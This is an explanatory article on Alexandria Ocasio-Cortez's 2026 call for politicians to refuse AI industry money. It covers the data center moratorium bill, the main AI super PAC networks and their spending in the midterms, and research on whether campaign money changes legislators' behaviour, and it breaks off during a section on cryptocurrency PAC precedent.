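# Ocasio-Cortez's call for politicians to refuse AI industry money

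## What Ocasio-Cortez asked for, and how money reaches a candidate

On 26 March 2026 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of the U.S. House of Representatives from New York, called on politicians to pledge not to take money from the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. The midterm elections, in which Americans choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate, were seven months away. Congress had passed no general law on AI, and the White House had just asked it to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws that the administration found too burdensome (Daly, 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Companies and investors with a stake in the outcome were already spending millions of dollars on congressional races.

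"AI money" here means political money from AI companies, their executives, investors or employees, or from groups they fund. Ocasio-Cortez used the phrase without defining it. The missing definition matters because American election law treats a donation to a campaign very differently from an advertisement about a candidate.

### The post and its four claims

Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal for AI data* (2026) reproduced the short post on X in which Ocasio-Cortez made her appeal. She wrote that politicians, "especially Dems", should pledge to refuse AI industry money. "They are buying up influence ahead of the midterms," she wrote of the industry, and Democrats who took its money would "lose authority and trust as the public bears the cost." She added, "Their money will end up being toxic anyway. People are catching on."

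There are four claims in this, and they need different kinds of evidence.

The claim that the industry is buying influence is true only if some politician acts differently because of the money. Federal filings show a good deal about who spends what, but not whether the spending changes how politicians behave. A week later, David Primo, a professor at the University of Rochester, took the opposite view of the same spending. Kofsky (2026) reported in *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* that Primo said the groups were using their funds to convince voters, with no secrecy or bribery, and that this "might actually be democracy functioning really well". The two views are closer than they look, because advertising aimed at voters can also frighten a legislator who expects to be its next target.

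In her warning about authority and trust, Ocasio-Cortez was predicting what the public would think of particular Democrats. She did not explain why she named authority separately from trust. She seems to have meant that legislators who have taken the industry's money have less standing to regulate it, whatever voters otherwise think of them.

"The public bears the cost" is a claim about how AI affects households and workers, not about campaign finance itself. It gives the reason for the rest of the argument, which is that voters would resent the money because the industry's growth burdens them.

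Her last claim, that the money is toxic, is a prediction about elections. With the word "anyway", she gives even a candidate who sees nothing wrong with the money a reason to refuse it. This prediction also covers more candidates than the one about trust, which applies only to Democrats who take AI money. If the money itself is toxic, it could also hurt a candidate whom an AI-funded group supports without asking.

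Ocasio-Cortez did not offer a written pledge to sign, a list of companies, a way to check compliance or a penalty for breaking the promise. Candidates who wanted to follow her call would have had to decide for themselves whether a donation from a Google engineer counted, and whether money from Anthropic, which had given $20 million to a group that wants more AI regulation, was as bad as money from donors who want less.

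Justin Pearson, a Tennessee state representative then running for Congress, agreed without waiting for the details. His full reply, as quoted by Fox News, was "Yes!!!!!!!!" The Democrats who criticized Ocasio-Cortez that week were mostly objecting to a bill she had announced the day before. Latin Times (2026) reported those objections alongside her post.

### The data center moratorium

On 25 March, Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, held a press conference at the Capitol to present the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Sanders introduced it in the Senate that day, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. Her office listed nine cosponsors, all Democrats, in *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

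The bill would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers, the large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI models. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would apply the ban to any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models at scale. The ban would also apply to any site that has a power capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or server racks that use a very large amount of power, whatever its owner computes there.

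The ban has no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium in one of them. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before release. Policies to prevent job losses from AI would have to be in place, and the companies' wealth would have to be shared with the public. Any data center built afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive a government subsidy, and the affected community could reject it. The bill would meanwhile bar exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. These conditions are demanding, so the "temporary" pause could last for years.

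John Fetterman, a Democratic senator from Pennsylvania, objected that the pause would give China the lead in AI. "A moratorium is China First," he wrote on X, adding that the United States could put "appropriate guardrails in place" without one. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called the idea "idiocy" for much the same reason, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. The bill's export ban only partly answers their objection. It would keep American chips out of Chinese data centers until China adopted similar laws, but China could still build data centers with its own chips.

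Few people expected the bill to pass. According to Daly, most lawmakers in both parties opposed a moratorium, and in late August LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) still listed the House version as pending in committee.

The bill and the post are still connected. At the press conference, Sanders blamed Congress's inaction on "$150 million and more" in campaign contributions and super PAC money. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that Ocasio-Cortez said "The story of AI is a story of corruption" and accused the corporations behind it of lobbying politicians to "sit back and do nothing". If they are right, no bill like hers can pass while legislators depend on the industry's money, and the pledge she called for the next morning is the obvious next step.

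### Which costs the public bears

The press conference also shows what Ocasio-Cortez had in mind when she wrote that the public bears the cost. Electricity came up most. In remarks carried by WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), she said technology companies were racing to build thousands of data centers and covering the expense by "jacking up the utility costs of everyday Americans". She blamed AI for more than 54,000 layoffs in the previous year and warned that companies were using it to automate the collection of personal data. In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), she also warned about sexually explicit deepfakes, which are fabricated images of real people, and immigration agents' use of AI for surveillance.

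Electricity is the easiest of these costs to measure, and the national effect so far looks small. Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, examined 385 data centers and the 42 utilities that serve them, and estimated what prices would have been without the capacity that companies added between 2020 and 2025. They attribute about 4% of the rise in household electricity prices over those years to data centers (Nordqvist, 2026, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*). That is $1.70 per megawatt-hour, or $1.70 a month for a household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Netessine was an Amazon Scholar until April 2026. The three researchers took no research funding from the companies discussed. Using a different method, MIT researchers reached an estimate of a similar order of magnitude, finding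 that data centers raised residential rates by 2.1% from 2010 to 2024 (EconoTimes, 2026, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*).

Some researchers doubt that households pay anything extra. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (2026), from EPRI, a research institute that works closely with utilities, argues that the cost per unit of running a power system falls as demand grows, because the same plants and lines serve more customers. It finds no evidence that utilities have shifted data centers' costs onto households.

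National averages don't show regional differences, though. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in Virginia, Pennsylvania, Ohio and other states with many data centers. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and forecast data center demand accounted for 9% of PJM's wholesale power price in the first seven months of 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, according to Utility Dive (2026). If suppliers passed on the full amount, the same household would pay about $10 a month more. The monitor counted only the charge for reserving enough generating capacity, not any effect on energy or transmission prices.

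Ocasio-Cortez's claim therefore holds up better for particular regions than for the country as a whole. She said construction was inflating bills "in communities across the country", which is easier to support than the claim that AI explains why American electricity got expensive. In a Washington Post interview excerpted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026), Netessine blames the increase mostly on gas prices, an aging grid and damage from storms and fires. But Ocasio-Cortez's prediction about toxic money may depend more on what voters believe than on what economists estimate. President Trump, who opposes the moratorium, said that same month that the companies "need some PR help" because people expect a data center to push up their electricity prices.

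### Five routes from a donor to a candidate

A donor can help a candidate for Congress in several ways. The law limits some of them tightly and others hardly at all.

The simplest way is a personal gift to the candidate's campaign. The limit on these gifts is the same for an AI executive as for a junior programmer, and it applies separately to the primary and the general election. One person may therefore give the same candidate up to $7,000 over the two-year cycle, as Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains.

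A company may not give a federal candidate money from its own treasury. It may set up a corporate PAC (political action committee), which collects voluntary contributions from its staff and gives limited sums to candidates. Most established PACs qualify for multicandidate status, which raises their limit from $3,500 to $5,000 per election. If twenty executives each gave the full $7,000 allowed across a primary and a general election, a campaign would receive $140,000, fourteen times what their employer's PAC could give, and a candidate who refused only corporate PAC money could still accept all of it.

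Leadership PACs add a step between the donor and the candidate. A sitting politician runs one, raises money for it from individuals and other PACs, and gives the money to fellow candidates, usually to win their goodwill. An AI company's PAC can give to a senior Democrat's leadership PAC, which then gives to a newcomer in a close race. The newcomer's report lists the senior Democrat's committee and not the company, so anyone looking for the AI money also has to check the leadership PAC's filings.

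A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must report its donors and may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It buys its own advertisements, mailings and canvassing, which is why people call this outside spending. Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network. That is nearly 1,800 times the most he could give any one candidate directly.

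Dark money comes through groups, usually nonprofits, that don't have to name their donors. The usual form is a "social welfare" organization, or 501(c)(4), which may spend on elections as long as politics is not its primary purpose. It may also give to a super PAC, whose report then lists the nonprofit but not the nonprofit's donors. Both sides of the AI dispute have such a group. Common Dreams, citing the tracking project AI Money Watch, describes one called Build American AI that operates alongside Leading the Future's super PACs. On the side that wants more regulation, a spokesperson for the nonprofit Public First Action told Kofsky that it does not disclose its donors, though its allied super PACs would disclose theirs. The public knows about Anthropic's $20 million gift to Public First Action because Anthropic announced it.

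The table compares these routes. The limits come from *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law.

| Route | Most that one person may put in | Most that may go to a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual gift | – | $3,500 per election |
| Corporate PAC | $5,000 a year | $5,000 per election with multicandidate status, otherwise $3,500 |
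| Leadership PAC | $5,000 a year | The same as a corporate PAC |
| Super PAC | No limit; companies and unions may give too | Nothing; unlimited independent spending |
| Dark-money nonprofit | No limit | Nothing; independent spending without a dollar limit |

Donors can also give to the political parties, which then support candidates. A candidate's personal pledge would not cover these donations. One person may give a national party committee $44,300 a year, and more to its special accounts for conventions, buildings and legal costs.

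### Why outside spending has no limit

The gap between the top and bottom of that table comes from court rulings. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress may limit gifts to a candidate, since a large gift can be made in exchange for a political act, but may not limit what people spend on their own speech about a candidate. Corporations remained under a separate ban until January 2010, when the Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC*. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit corporation, wanted to distribute a film attacking Hillary Clinton during the 2008 primaries. Five of the nine justices ruled that it could, and that companies and unions may spend their own funds on elections as long as they act independently of the candidate. The majority reasoned that spending a candidate has not arranged involves no exchange of money for acts, and so no corruption that would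 justify a limit. Two months later, a federal appeals court in Washington extended this reasoning in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*. SpeechNow planned only independent spending and wanted to accept gifts larger than the $5,000 a year that the law then allowed. The judges concluded that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a gift to a group that does nothing else. They struck down the limit on gifts to such groups, which are now known as super PACs.

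That chain depends on the spending being independent. If a campaign and an outside group plan an advertisement together, the law counts its cost as a contribution to the campaign, and a super PAC may not make such contributions. The chain also depends on the premise that independent spending does not corrupt. Ocasio-Cortez rejects that premise when she speaks of the industry buying influence through the midterms. Justice John Paul Stevens rejected it too, in the main dissent in *Citizens United*, arguing that money can buy access and gratitude without an explicit bargain.

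These rules also make the phrase "taking super PAC money" misleading. By May 2026 Sanders was urging Democrats not to take such money, especially from AI-linked groups, according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI* (2026). Taken literally, his request was already required by law, since no super PAC may give a federal candidate anything. A candidate can discourage a super PAC's help or publicly reject it, but the group remains free to spend. A candidate who returns an AI executive's $3,500 check, for example, cannot stop that executive from paying for television advertisements through a super PAC.

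## Who is spending AI money, and on what

Most of the AI money in the 2026 midterms went into super PACs. In earlier elections, Silicon Valley's money reached politicians mostly through executives' personal gifts and corporate PACs, according to Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade (WYSU, *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections*, 2026).

Two networks did most of the new spending. Leading the Future wants light regulation under a single national law, while Public First Action wants stronger safeguards. People who build or invest in AI fund both networks.

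### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025. Most of its money comes from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million in 2025. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) also lists as donors the investor Ron Conway, the AI company Perplexity and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir.

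Leading the Future collects money and passes most of it to two other super PACs in its network, which buy the advertisements. Think Big targets Democratic voters and American Mission targets Republicans. By early November, Leading the Future had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million to each of the two, according to Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. FEC filings do not list the donors to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit.

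In its mission statement, Leading the Future opposes policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the lead in AI, and the politicians who support them. Its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say they back candidates who will work for a national framework that creates jobs and protects users and families.

How much the network has raised depends on whether promises are counted. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but according to The Texas Tribune it had received only a little more than $50 million by then. It received another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That brought the amount received to about $75 million by the end of March, five days after Ocasio-Cortez's post, and Leading the Future still had about $51 million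 of it. By then the network was announcing a total of more than $140 million for all its groups.

The difference probably consists of pledges, plus money for parts of the network that don't report to the FEC. Pledges can fall through. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff.

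The autumn figures have the same problem. Koltai, citing FEC filings, writes that the network received $125 million from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. But Leading the Future paid out $52 million and the whole network reported holding $34 million in October, which adds up to only $86 million. The $86 million figure fits better with the just over $20 million that Stan says was left after the election.

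The money is also hard to trace. American Mission has reported paying $17.4 million since December to one new Delaware company, Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big has paid $21.3 million to another, Lantern Production Consultants. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by The Intercept, explains that these payments cover everything from ad production to consulting. The filings name the Delaware companies but not any pollsters or advertising firms they hired. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint in May alleging that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future says its methods are legal.

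### Public First Action and Anthropic's restricted gift

Public First Action, a nonprofit, began a few months after Leading the Future as a counterweight to it. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helps lead it. The group spends on elections through three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both.

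The group says its purpose is "mitigating major AI risks", as quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). It wants companies that make advanced AI to tell the authorities in advance what they are doing, and wants legal protection for employees who expose dangerous work. It also favors export controls on AI chips, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026).

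At the end of March, Public First Action's only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude and had given $20 million in February. Carson said at the time that the nonprofit had more than $50 million, while its three super PACs together held less than $3 million. By 30 June the group claimed to have raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Nobody can check that number against FEC filings. Carson told CNBC that employees of OpenAI, Google and X had contributed. Anthropic gave a second $20 million in July.

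The super PACs' receipts are public. Koltai found that Public First Action had given them $24.3 million by early November: $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values and $1 million to Public First PAC.

None of that money is supposed to come from Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) wrote in July that both its gifts were only for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". A spokesman for the group had already told CNBC that this applied to the first gift, made in February. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had presented that gift as support for candidates, and many later reports did much the same.

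The numbers are consistent with that. If Public First Action had raised $80 million by the end of June and $20 million came from Anthropic, other donors gave about $60 million, more than twice what the super PACs received. But when Anthropic pays for a group's policy work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. The public also has to take the restriction on trust, since the nonprofit doesn't publish accounts showing how it used each gift.

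Anthropic's staff have given without any such restriction. Chief executive Dario Amodei and five employees gave more than $2.2 million to Public First's super PAC, according to InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), which cites a Bloomberg report. Amodei gave $1 million of that.

### What the two networks disagree about

Both networks say they want rules for AI. Both support some safeguards, such as protections for children online, and can accept a national standard. They disagree mainly about pre-emption.

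Supporters of pre-emption argue that separate AI laws in every state would confuse and slow down companies that operate nationwide. Opponents answer that states can pass AI laws while Congress is gridlocked. They warn that if a federal law cancelled the state rules and put little in their place, companies would have hardly any rules to follow. Opponents were worried when the White House, in its March 2026 framework, asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

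Neither network takes the extreme position, though. Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws as such. Carson told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order." They mainly disagree about how strict a federal law would have to be before it replaced state laws.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly, co-wrote it. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act, she persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, which brought it closer to a California law. Leading the Future then supported the act, so it can fairly say that it accepts some state regulation. But when Bores ran for Congress, the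 network spent about $8 million against him, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version. Micah Lasher, who beat him in the primary, had also co-sponsored the act, but the industry did not attack him in the same way.

### Meta, Innovation Council Action and smaller groups

Meta has focused on state elections. By mid-March, a Meta-backed PAC had spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, including races for the legislature and for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. Meta owns AI data center campuses in Texas, and the leaders of both chambers of the legislature have made data centers a priority for the 2027 session. In California, Meta funds its own super PAC and, with Google, another that focuses on state legislative races.

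A pledge that only members of Congress signed would not cover any of this state-level spending, yet state legislators will keep writing much of the country's AI law unless Congress pre-empts them. Leading the Future has also spent money on state politics. It sent $3 million to a Florida committee, American Mission Florida, in the first quarter, and has funded a PAC supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor.

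White House adviser David Sacks backs Innovation Council Action, which, like Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit. The group plans to score legislators on how far they support President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. Unlike Leading the Future, it ties its support to Trump's agenda, which makes it less likely to support Democrats.

On the side that wants more regulation, Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million by October for its super PAC and nonprofit together. Curi reports that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the elections by then. Some of those donors are researchers at AI companies, including OpenAI, while others have little to do with the industry. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, started a super PAC that spent $3.3 million on Bores.

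### Why the totals differ

Published totals for 2026 range from $44 million to more than $500 million, mostly because they count different things.

The two main networks had spent $44 million on congressional candidates by the end of June, according to CNBC. *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), by the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the big technology companies, counts all the money 17 PACs had raised, including money they had not spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts only gifts from AI developers and a few named individuals. White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) also covers the cryptocurrency industry, whose main super PAC is Fairshake.

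| Total | As of | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $44 million | End of June | Spending by the two main networks on congressional races | CNBC |
| More than $237 million | 12 June | Money raised by 17 PACs | The Tech Oversight Project |
| More than $180 million | 29 September | Gifts from AI developers and named executives and investors | Campaign Legal Center |
| $79 million | 5 November | Spending by AI super PACs on House and Senate races | Stan |
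| $250 million | 13 November | Spending by AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | White |

The last two figures are consistent, because White attributes $170 million of her total to cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $80 million for AI. That is the best single figure for what AI super PACs spent on the congressional elections. The two main networks account for roughly $60 million of it.

In *Tech Influence Watch*, White reports an even larger number, $526.6 million, which covers contributions from both industries' companies and the people associated with them. She warns against adding contributions to what PACs raised or spent, because that counts the same money more than once. For example, a gift from Andreessen to Leading the Future would be counted again when it was transferred to American Mission, and a third time when it was spent on an advertisement in Texas.

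OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025. A pledge about campaign money would not cover this spending.

### Which parties and candidates benefited

Leading the Future gave its Democratic and Republican arms the same amount, but by October it had backed more Republicans (over 25) than Democrats (over 15). Think Big also spent part of its money attacking Bores. The network says it backs both parties because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which requires support from both sides.

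Including transfers through Public First PAC, Public First Action gave about $19 million to its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, and about $8 million to its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. But the network spent about $15 million on Bores alone. If nearly all of that came from Jobs and Democracy, less was left for all other Democrats than went to the Republican arm. In July, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

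By midsummer, the two networks had spent far more for and against Bores, who was running for a seat in Manhattan, than on any other candidate. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the amount at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. WYSU reports more than $23 million for the two networks, and $29 million including other technology groups such as Larsen's.

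The other sums were much smaller. The table lists some of the larger ones that The Texas Tribune and Axios reported in the spring. Later spending may have raised them.

| Candidate | Party and state | Super PAC | Support | Counted through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valerie Foushee | Democrat, North Carolina | Jobs and Democracy | $1.6 million | End of March |
| Chris Gober | Republican, Texas | American Mission | $747,000 | Late February |
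| Tom Sell | Republican, Texas | American Mission | $579,000 | March |
| Jessica Steinmann | Republican, Texas | American Mission | $511,000 | March |
| Carlos De La Cruz | Republican, Texas | Defending Our Values | $480,000 | March primary |

Even these amounts can matter a lot in a House primary, where most candidates have little money for advertising. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober.

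Both networks favored primaries and spent little on the races that would decide control of Congress. Sledge calculated in late October that 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The main exception was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina.

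### What the advertisements said

Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks and found that many did not mention AI. Voters who saw the advertisements would often not have known they were connected to AI.

American Mission spent about $372,000 to air an advertisement that called Gober a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior". Its closest reference to AI was a line about technology investment in Texas to "defeat China". The group's advertisement for Steinmann promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", back the police and make life more affordable. In Utah, Think Big, which is funded by the same donors, told voters that they could trust Ben McAdams, a Democrat, because he had "fought back against MAGA".

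Public First Action's super PACs did the same in Texas, where Defending Our Values supported De La Cruz and Jobs and Democracy supported Colin Allred, a Democrat. Their advertisements took opposite sides on Trump and didn't mention AI. That omission is harder to reconcile with the network's stated aim of educating the public about AI. The network may have concluded, like its rival, that other subjects win more votes.

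The campaign against Bores used both approaches. An early advertisement discussed AI policy, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Another attacked him over immigration enforcement and never mentioned AI. Bores had once worked for Palantir, which sells software to the immigration authorities. Palantir's co-founder Lonsdale is a donor to Leading the Future.

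Voters can't identify the AI money from the groups' names either, since "American Mission" and "Jobs and Democracy" could belong to almost any cause. The Texas Tribune connects the lack of any mention of AI in the ads to polls in which most voters are skeptical of AI and don't want data centers near their homes. If so, the networks seem to have judged that their cause would not help their candidates, which supports part of what Ocasio-Cortez said. But leaving AI out of the ads also makes her prediction less likely to come true, since voters can't hold AI money against a candidate if they don't know about it. An opponent may have to tell them, as in South Carolina, where Graham's Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, began calling her "Data Center Darline".

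## Whether campaign money changes what politicians do

Ocasio-Cortez accused the AI industry of "buying up influence" but did not explain what the industry was getting for its money. A donation or an advertisement might persuade a legislator to vote differently. It might buy access, which means time with the legislator or a senior aide. Or it might help the donor's allies win elections and frighten politicians who would otherwise oppose the donor.

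Each possibility needs its own evidence. To show that money changed a vote, a researcher has to estimate how the legislator would have voted without it. Access is easier to study because researchers can observe whether an office grants a meeting. Fear is the hardest to study because a legislator who drops a bill to avoid a fight with a super PAC has little reason to admit it.

### The donors' reply

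Political donors usually say they support candidates who already agree with them, and both of the main AI networks describe their spending this way. If that fully explains their donations, a legislator who votes as her donors wish would have voted that way without the money.

Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, so donations and votes can line up even when no gift has changed anyone's mind. This is why lists of donations and votes settle so little. Such lists can also hide real influence, as Kalla and Broockman point out in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. Donors may ignore their safest allies and spend on wavering legislators, who will still vote with them less often than those allies do. Donations that change votes can therefore appear to have no effect. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 survey of research on campaign finance,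 which found that more than 75% of it was inconclusive or contradictory.

Donors may truthfully say that a candidate already agreed with them and still have bought influence, because a candidate who hopes for their support can adopt their position before asking for it. Donors can also change the law without changing any legislator's mind, by helping to elect different legislators.

### Votes

Sugar policy is an unusually good test because the House voted twice on nearly the same question. In June 2013, an amendment to cut federal support for the sugar industry failed by 206 votes to 221. Over the next five years, the industry raised its contributions to sitting House members by more than 50% after inflation. In May 2018, a similar amendment failed by 137 votes to 278.

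Comparing each district with itself across the two votes controls for anything about the district that stayed the same, such as a long-standing sugar mill. Among the 93 districts whose vote switched, the estimated chance of a vote against the industry was about 75% for a representative who received no sugar money and about 20% for one who received $15,500.

The donors' reply is still partly convincing here. In 32 of the 93 districts, a newcomer voted with the industry after a predecessor had voted against it, and sugar contributions there roughly quadrupled. The industry may have found newcomers who agreed with it. But 47 representatives who voted both times also switched to voting with the industry, and their sugar contributions rose by about two-thirds. The sums were small, and almost none of the money went through super PACs. The sugar program costs each American only about $10 a year,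 so few voters were likely to notice how their representative voted.

Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch looked for signs of influence in share prices. If a company gets favors from politicians it has funded, investors should bid up its shares when one of them wins. The researchers gathered data on nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies, and focused on very close races in which a company had funded only one of the candidates. The outcome of such races is close to random, so companies whose candidate narrowly won are comparable to those whose candidate narrowly lost. The two groups' share prices moved almost identically after the election, according to the researchers' summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The researchers could rule out an average gain of more than 0.3% of a company's value.

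A 0.3% gain in a company's value could still be worth far more than its donations. Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017) describes an earlier version of the study, in which the median company was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 per election cycle. For a company of that size, a 0.3% gain would be $3 million. The study is therefore good evidence that corporate PACs don't routinely buy favors that greatly raise a company's value, but it can't rule out smaller favors worth many times the donation.

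Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, used a similar method and found much larger effects. He studied close special elections, which fill seats left vacant between regular elections. Shares in companies that had funded the winners outperformed shares in companies that had funded the losers by 1.7% to 6.8% of company value. There are far fewer special elections, so a few unusual ones could account for the result, and the larger study deserves more weight.

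Neither study provides much evidence about AI super PACs. Both examine small, capped donations to candidates, not outside spending. They also measure what one company gains from having one more ally in office, whereas pre-emption would need a majority in Congress and would benefit the whole AI industry, including companies that gave nothing.

There is less research on outside spending. Balles, Matter and Stutzer matched House votes on more than 1,100 bills between 2005 and 2018 with the positions interest groups took on those bills and the money the groups spent. They found that votes were systematically associated with both independent spending and direct contributions. This is the closest evidence to Ocasio-Cortez's claim, but it doesn't show that the money changed votes, because the same pattern would appear if groups spent heavily to elect politicians who already agreed with them.

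### Access

The best evidence that money changes how politicians behave comes from Kalla and Broockman's experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal organization, sought support in Congress for a bill to ban a chemical. It emailed 191 House offices, all of one party, and asked each for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen CREDO members who lived nearby. All these members had donated to political campaigns. The researchers randomly chose 64 offices to receive an email that called the visitors "local campaign donors". The email to the other 127 called them "local constituents".

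The member of Congress or the chief of staff, the office's most senior aide, agreed to meet the "donors" in 12.5% of offices and the "constituents" in 2.4%. If the label had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred such experiments. The two groups were about equally likely to get a meeting with somebody (48% and 43%), so the donors' advantage was in meeting more senior people.

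The percentages represent eight offices in one group and three in the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The experiment also can't show whether meetings change policy. Only nine legislators signed on to the bill during the study, and the proportion was the same in both groups.

CREDO's email didn't say which campaigns the visitors had given to, so offices were responding to people who give money in general. Someone who has put millions of dollars into a super PAC is a much more conspicuous donor. Even a legislator who has never taken AI money may therefore make time for an AI donor. She may, for example, hope to keep the donor from funding her next opponent, and pledging to refuse the donor's money doesn't remove that motive.

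Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, ran an experiment with cities and towns in five states and found no evidence that donors had better access. But they tested compliance with public records requests, which local governments are legally obliged to answer, whereas members of Congress can choose whom to meet. Their result is a reason not to assume that donors get better treatment everywhere, but it doesn't contradict the result for Congress.

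### Winning elections and scaring opponents

Outside spending can affect who wins. Before 2010, only some states restricted the funding of groups that advertise independently in elections. The rulings in *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow.org* forced those states to drop their restrictions. *After citizens united* compares them with the states that had no such restrictions. Republican candidates did better and legislatures became more conservative in the states that dropped their restrictions.

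That evidence covers outside money as a whole, most of which favors one party or the other. The AI networks back candidates of both parties, so their success would show up in the winners' views on AI, which studies of party control cannot detect.

The networks could also influence politicians in races where they spend nothing, because their reputation and available money may be enough. Legislators who are thinking of writing AI laws could, for instance, take Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores as a warning. Kalla and Broockman compare the problem of measuring such threats to that of police who judge the role of guns in robberies by counting only the guns that were fired.

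### The cryptocurrency precedent

Andreessen Horowitz had earlier been one of the main funders of the super PAC Fairshake, along with the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple. Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, has also been Fairshake's spokesman.

Fairshake's most prominent target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and distrusted cryptocurrency. A Fairshake affiliate spent about $40 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno, and Brown lost. Eight months later, in July 2025, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on cryptocurrency. It covers stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar in safe assets for each dollar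 of tokens, and in exchange they get the legal recognition the industry had wanted for years.

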